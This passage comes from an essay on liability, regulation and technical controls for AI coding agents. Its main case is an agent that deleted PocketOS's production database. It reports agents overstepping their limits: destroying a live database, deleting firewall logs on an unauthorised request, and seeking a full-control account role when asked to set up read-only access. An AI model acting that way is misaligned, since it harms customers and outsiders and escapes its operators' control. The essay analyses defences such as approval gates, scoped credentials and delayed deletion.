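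Even so, Ana may not receive much. The directive covers her material losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files, but she gets compensation for distress only if national law allows it.

Most damage that coding agents do at work falls outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, which is a wider exclusion than the one for physical property used exclusively for work. If the same fault damaged a laptop that Ana uses at home and at work, she could claim for the laptop, but probably not for a photograph that she also uses on her shop's website. The directive doesn't cover a leaked password either, because it lists the destruction and corruption of data but not its disclosure.

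### Advice from security agencies

National cyber security agencies have given much more specific advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out most work on a live customer database.

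The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They want the system's designer or operator, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished, and want to stop agents from changing their own privileges.

In one of the agencies' examples, an agent has permission to write almost anywhere so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, no matter who asks. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and running agents where they cannot write to logs.

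This advice would have helped at PocketOS, but no regulator enforces it, and the agencies accept no liability for anyone who relies on it. In October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) added guidance for organisations where people create software by describing it to an AI.

Germany's information security office, the BSI, has included coding assistants in a technical guideline on secure software development. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sichere Softwareentwicklung mit Code-Assistenten*, a promotional article that quotes the guideline, describes it as optional. Before introducing a new tool, a company that follows the guideline must decide what the tool is for and what information it will process. The guideline also strongly recommends using AI tools, especially to look for security flaws.

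### Standards still under construction

NIST, the US standards agency, has several projects on agents, but so far they have produced more plans than finished standards. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for evidence to inform voluntary guidelines. The following month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents.

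The proposal drew more than 600 responses and led to ten principles in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST warns that guardrails alone are not enough and accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

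NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a plan to adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to AI, with one set for single agents and another for groups of agents. The name follows a September executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project's page, which NIST updated on 20 October, did not list either set as released. These controls could matter more than most voluntary standards because US federal agencies must already use the underlying catalogue.

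Also in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act without instruction during training or testing. The practices include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a list of the top ten risks for applications built on agents. They include attackers hijacking an agent's goal, misuse of tools and abuse of an agent's privileges. The list helps developers decide what to test for, but OWASP has no power to require testing.

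### Settings an organisation can impose

An employer can enforce some of this advice. In Claude Code, an administrator can use managed settings to choose the mode in which every developer's sessions start, or to turn off auto mode. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Administrators can also add "hard deny" rules, which tell the classifier to block an action even when the developer asks for it. Anthropic already has such a rule against sending code or secrets to an outside address. But a developer can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An organisation that wants a firm ban therefore has to restrict the modes its developers can use and back up the rule with controls outside the classifier. To protect a live database, for example, it could add a hard deny rule, give the agent a credential that cannot delete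 the database, and turn on the cloud provider's deletion protection.

Claude Code's settings do not control Codex or Cursor, so a developer can avoid them by switching to another agent. Limits on credentials cover more because they apply to any agent that uses those credentials. Someone in the organisation also needs to keep these limits up to date. ICAEW recommends that each agent have one named person who is responsible for its access, its safeguards and the results of its actions.

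Setting a company-wide default also protects against changes by the vendor. When auto mode became Claude Code's default, nothing changed for teams whose administrator had already set a different default. A trading firm would have to test a similar change to its controls before making it, but nobody using a coding agent to run a website has that duty.

### What PocketOS could claim

PocketOS could not claim under the new product liability directive, even if the directive had been in force and every company involved were European, because PocketOS is a company and the deleted database held business records. Its best chance of compensation would be a claim under its contracts.

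Software contracts commonly exclude claims for lost profits and lost data, and limit any other claim to the fees the customer has paid over a set period. If a contract limited claims to 12 months of fees and PocketOS paid the supplier $40 a month, it could recover at most $480. Courts sometimes refuse to apply such limits, for example after fraud or gross negligence, but this depends on the governing law and the contract's wording.

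The claim is also smaller because the data was recovered. PocketOS could seek the costs of the interruption, such as staff time and customer refunds, but no longer the value of the records.

PocketOS could base a claim against Cursor, the agent's maker, on the documentation that Crane quotes, which described guardrails against destructive commands. It would have to show that this description was a contractual promise, or a false statement it had relied on, and that the guardrails should have recognised this request as destructive. Cursor could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

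A claim against Anthropic, the model's maker, looks weaker. If PocketOS bought access to Claude only through Cursor, it may have no contract with Anthropic for this work. It could sue for negligence, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. PocketOS would also have to distinguish the model's role in the deletion from the roles of Cursor's harness and PocketOS's own token.

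The claim against Railway, the cloud host, has the clearest facts. Railway admitted to Chandler that the agent had used an old route that lacked delayed deletion, so PocketOS could argue that Railway knew how to make deletion safer. Railway could reply that its documentation warned customers about this. If PocketOS's plan promised faster support, it might also claim for Railway's slow response to its request for help.

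The rental firms would mostly have to claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it. A traveller who arrived to find no record of a booking could complain to the rental firm but probably had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

### The argument for mandatory controls

The case for requiring controls on coding agents, as the law does for trading algorithms, depends on three claims:

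1. Coding agents can do fast, irreversible harm to people who did not choose the risk.
2. Their makers and users do not bear enough of that harm to prevent it.
3. Regulators can specify effective controls and check whether companies have them.

There is little need for a new law if the harm falls only on willing users or if companies already have enough reason to prevent it. A law will also add paperwork without protecting anyone if nobody can specify a useful control.

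#### Harm to outsiders

The travellers at the rental desks had not chosen to give an agent access to their bookings. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. The article criticizes the October practices from NIST and the security agencies for addressing companies that train, test or use agents, but not the agents' victims.

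Those incidents happened during training and testing, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave when repairing a company's website. Mitiga also benefits when companies worry about such attacks, because it sells security services.

A sceptic can accept that coding agents sometimes harm outsiders but object that most do not. Many users work on their own projects, and a programmer with the same access token can delete the same database by hand. Nobody knows what share of agents' tasks end in serious harm. A law that required a student to install a kill switch before using a coding agent for homework would burden her for almost no benefit.

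This is a good reason to limit who has to comply, but not to reject the argument. A law could apply only where software can delete or change other people's data on a live system. A traveller loses a booking whether an agent or an employee deletes it, so the law could also cover people and ordinary scripts, as order limits cover both human traders and bots.

#### Who pays for the harm

A company has less reason to be careful with its customers' data if the customers would bear most of the loss. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its database, which would cost the company $50,000 and its customers $200,000. A control that costs $5,000 a year would halve the risk. On average, it would save the company $2,500 a year and its customers $10,000. The company would therefore have no financial reason to buy the control, even though the total savings exceed its cost.

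Halving the risk saves the company 5 per cent of $50,000, or $2,500 a year on average, so it won't pay $5,000 for the control. If its customers' losses are counted too, the control saves 5 per cent of $250,000, or $12,500, and is worth buying. These figures are invented, but any company has the same reason to skip a worthwhile control when others bear enough of the damage.

The best reply is that companies already act because they lose customers and reputation after an accident. Railway and Replit announced new safeguards soon after their accidents became public, without needing a new law. A company whose whole business depends on one database also has a strong reason to protect it.

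But both companies acted after the damage. Railway had left its API unchanged after an earlier customer lost a volume the same way, and most victims can't expect the publicity that PocketOS got.

Even if companies bear too little of the harm, legislators could rely on compensation instead of compulsory controls. They could extend the product liability rules to business data and let each company decide how to avoid a claim. Companies could then adopt better controls that no regulator had thought of. But liability would work poorly where a small company could not afford to pay, or where thousands of customers each lost too little to sue. A required control would help in both cases because it operates before anyone has to bring a claim.

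#### Code has no broker

The third claim is the hardest to defend. A trading bot's orders all pass through a broker, but a coding agent's actions don't all pass through any one point where the law could require a control.

A legal duty to have an "effective gate" would also be hard to check. A classifier can perform well in its maker's tests and poorly in someone else's, and its results can change with the next model update. A regulator could approve a product because it has a gate, without knowing whether the gate would stop a dangerous command.

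Cloud hosts and code-hosting services could do part of the broker's job. Railway receives every request to delete one of its storage volumes, whether an agent, a person or a script sent it. A code-hosting service can similarly block anyone from overwriting the shared history of a protected branch. These companies can apply the same rule to everyone, so they don't have to work out what the model intended.

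A regulator could, for example, require hosts to keep deleted databases and their backups for at least 48 hours, unless the owner confirms immediate deletion through a channel that the agent's token cannot use. An inspector could check this by deleting test databases through the website and every API route, then trying to restore them. That test would have revealed the missing delay at Railway before an agent deleted a database there.

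Another rule could require hosts to offer tokens limited to one operation and to refuse agents' requests for broader permissions. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. Anthropic's classifier caught the mismatch, but a cloud host could have blocked the change without one if the agent's credential had not allowed it to assign administrator roles.

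Hosts are still a weaker checkpoint than brokers. They have no control over files on a developer's laptop, where much of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' collection occurred. They also cannot easily tell a planned update of 10,000 prices from an accidental one, because both are permitted. And an agent may use several hosts in one task, so no host sees everything it does.

A broker has money at stake when a customer's orders go wrong, while a cloud host may lose little when a customer deletes its own data. This makes a legal duty on hosts more useful, but it also gives hosts a reason to oppose the duty, since they would have to pay for the extra storage and answer complaints from customers who want data deleted at once.

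The evidence for a narrow rule requiring cloud hosts to make deletion reversible is much stronger than the evidence for requiring every developer to run an approved gate. Delayed deletion is easy to specify and test, and it works even if the agent is mistaken or an attacker controls it.
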